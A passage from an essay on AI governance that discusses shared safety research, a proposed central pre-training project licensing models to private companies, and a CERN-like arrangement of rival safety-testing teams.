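Companies could also share safety research and still build their own models. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for training AI from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better, and presented it as a step towards safe AI. Both companies could use the method without merging. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose release started a much faster commercial race. Sharing safety research can therefore also speed up AI development, but keeping it secret would leave people who use other developers' models less safe.

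Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project that does only pre-training and safety tests, then gives several private companies access to models close to its best. The companies would adapt and sell these models. Under this arrangement, no Western company could gain by rushing the largest training runs, and the central project would have no customers of its own to exploit.

This division would have worked better a few years ago, when pre-training accounted for most of a model's ability. Developers now gain a great deal from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer. Private companies could therefore still race after receiving the shared model, and some might create dangerous abilities that the central tests had missed. The central project could require a second test before release, but it would then supervise much more than pre-training.

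Some rivalry can survive within a shared facility, as it does at CERN. Its largest particle collider has two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, which separate teams designed and run. Both teams found the Higgs boson in 2012, and each result was a check on the other. An AI project could have two teams with different methods and separate managers, each trying to find dangerous behaviour in the other's models. Both would still depend on the same funders, who could close either team if they disliked its findings.
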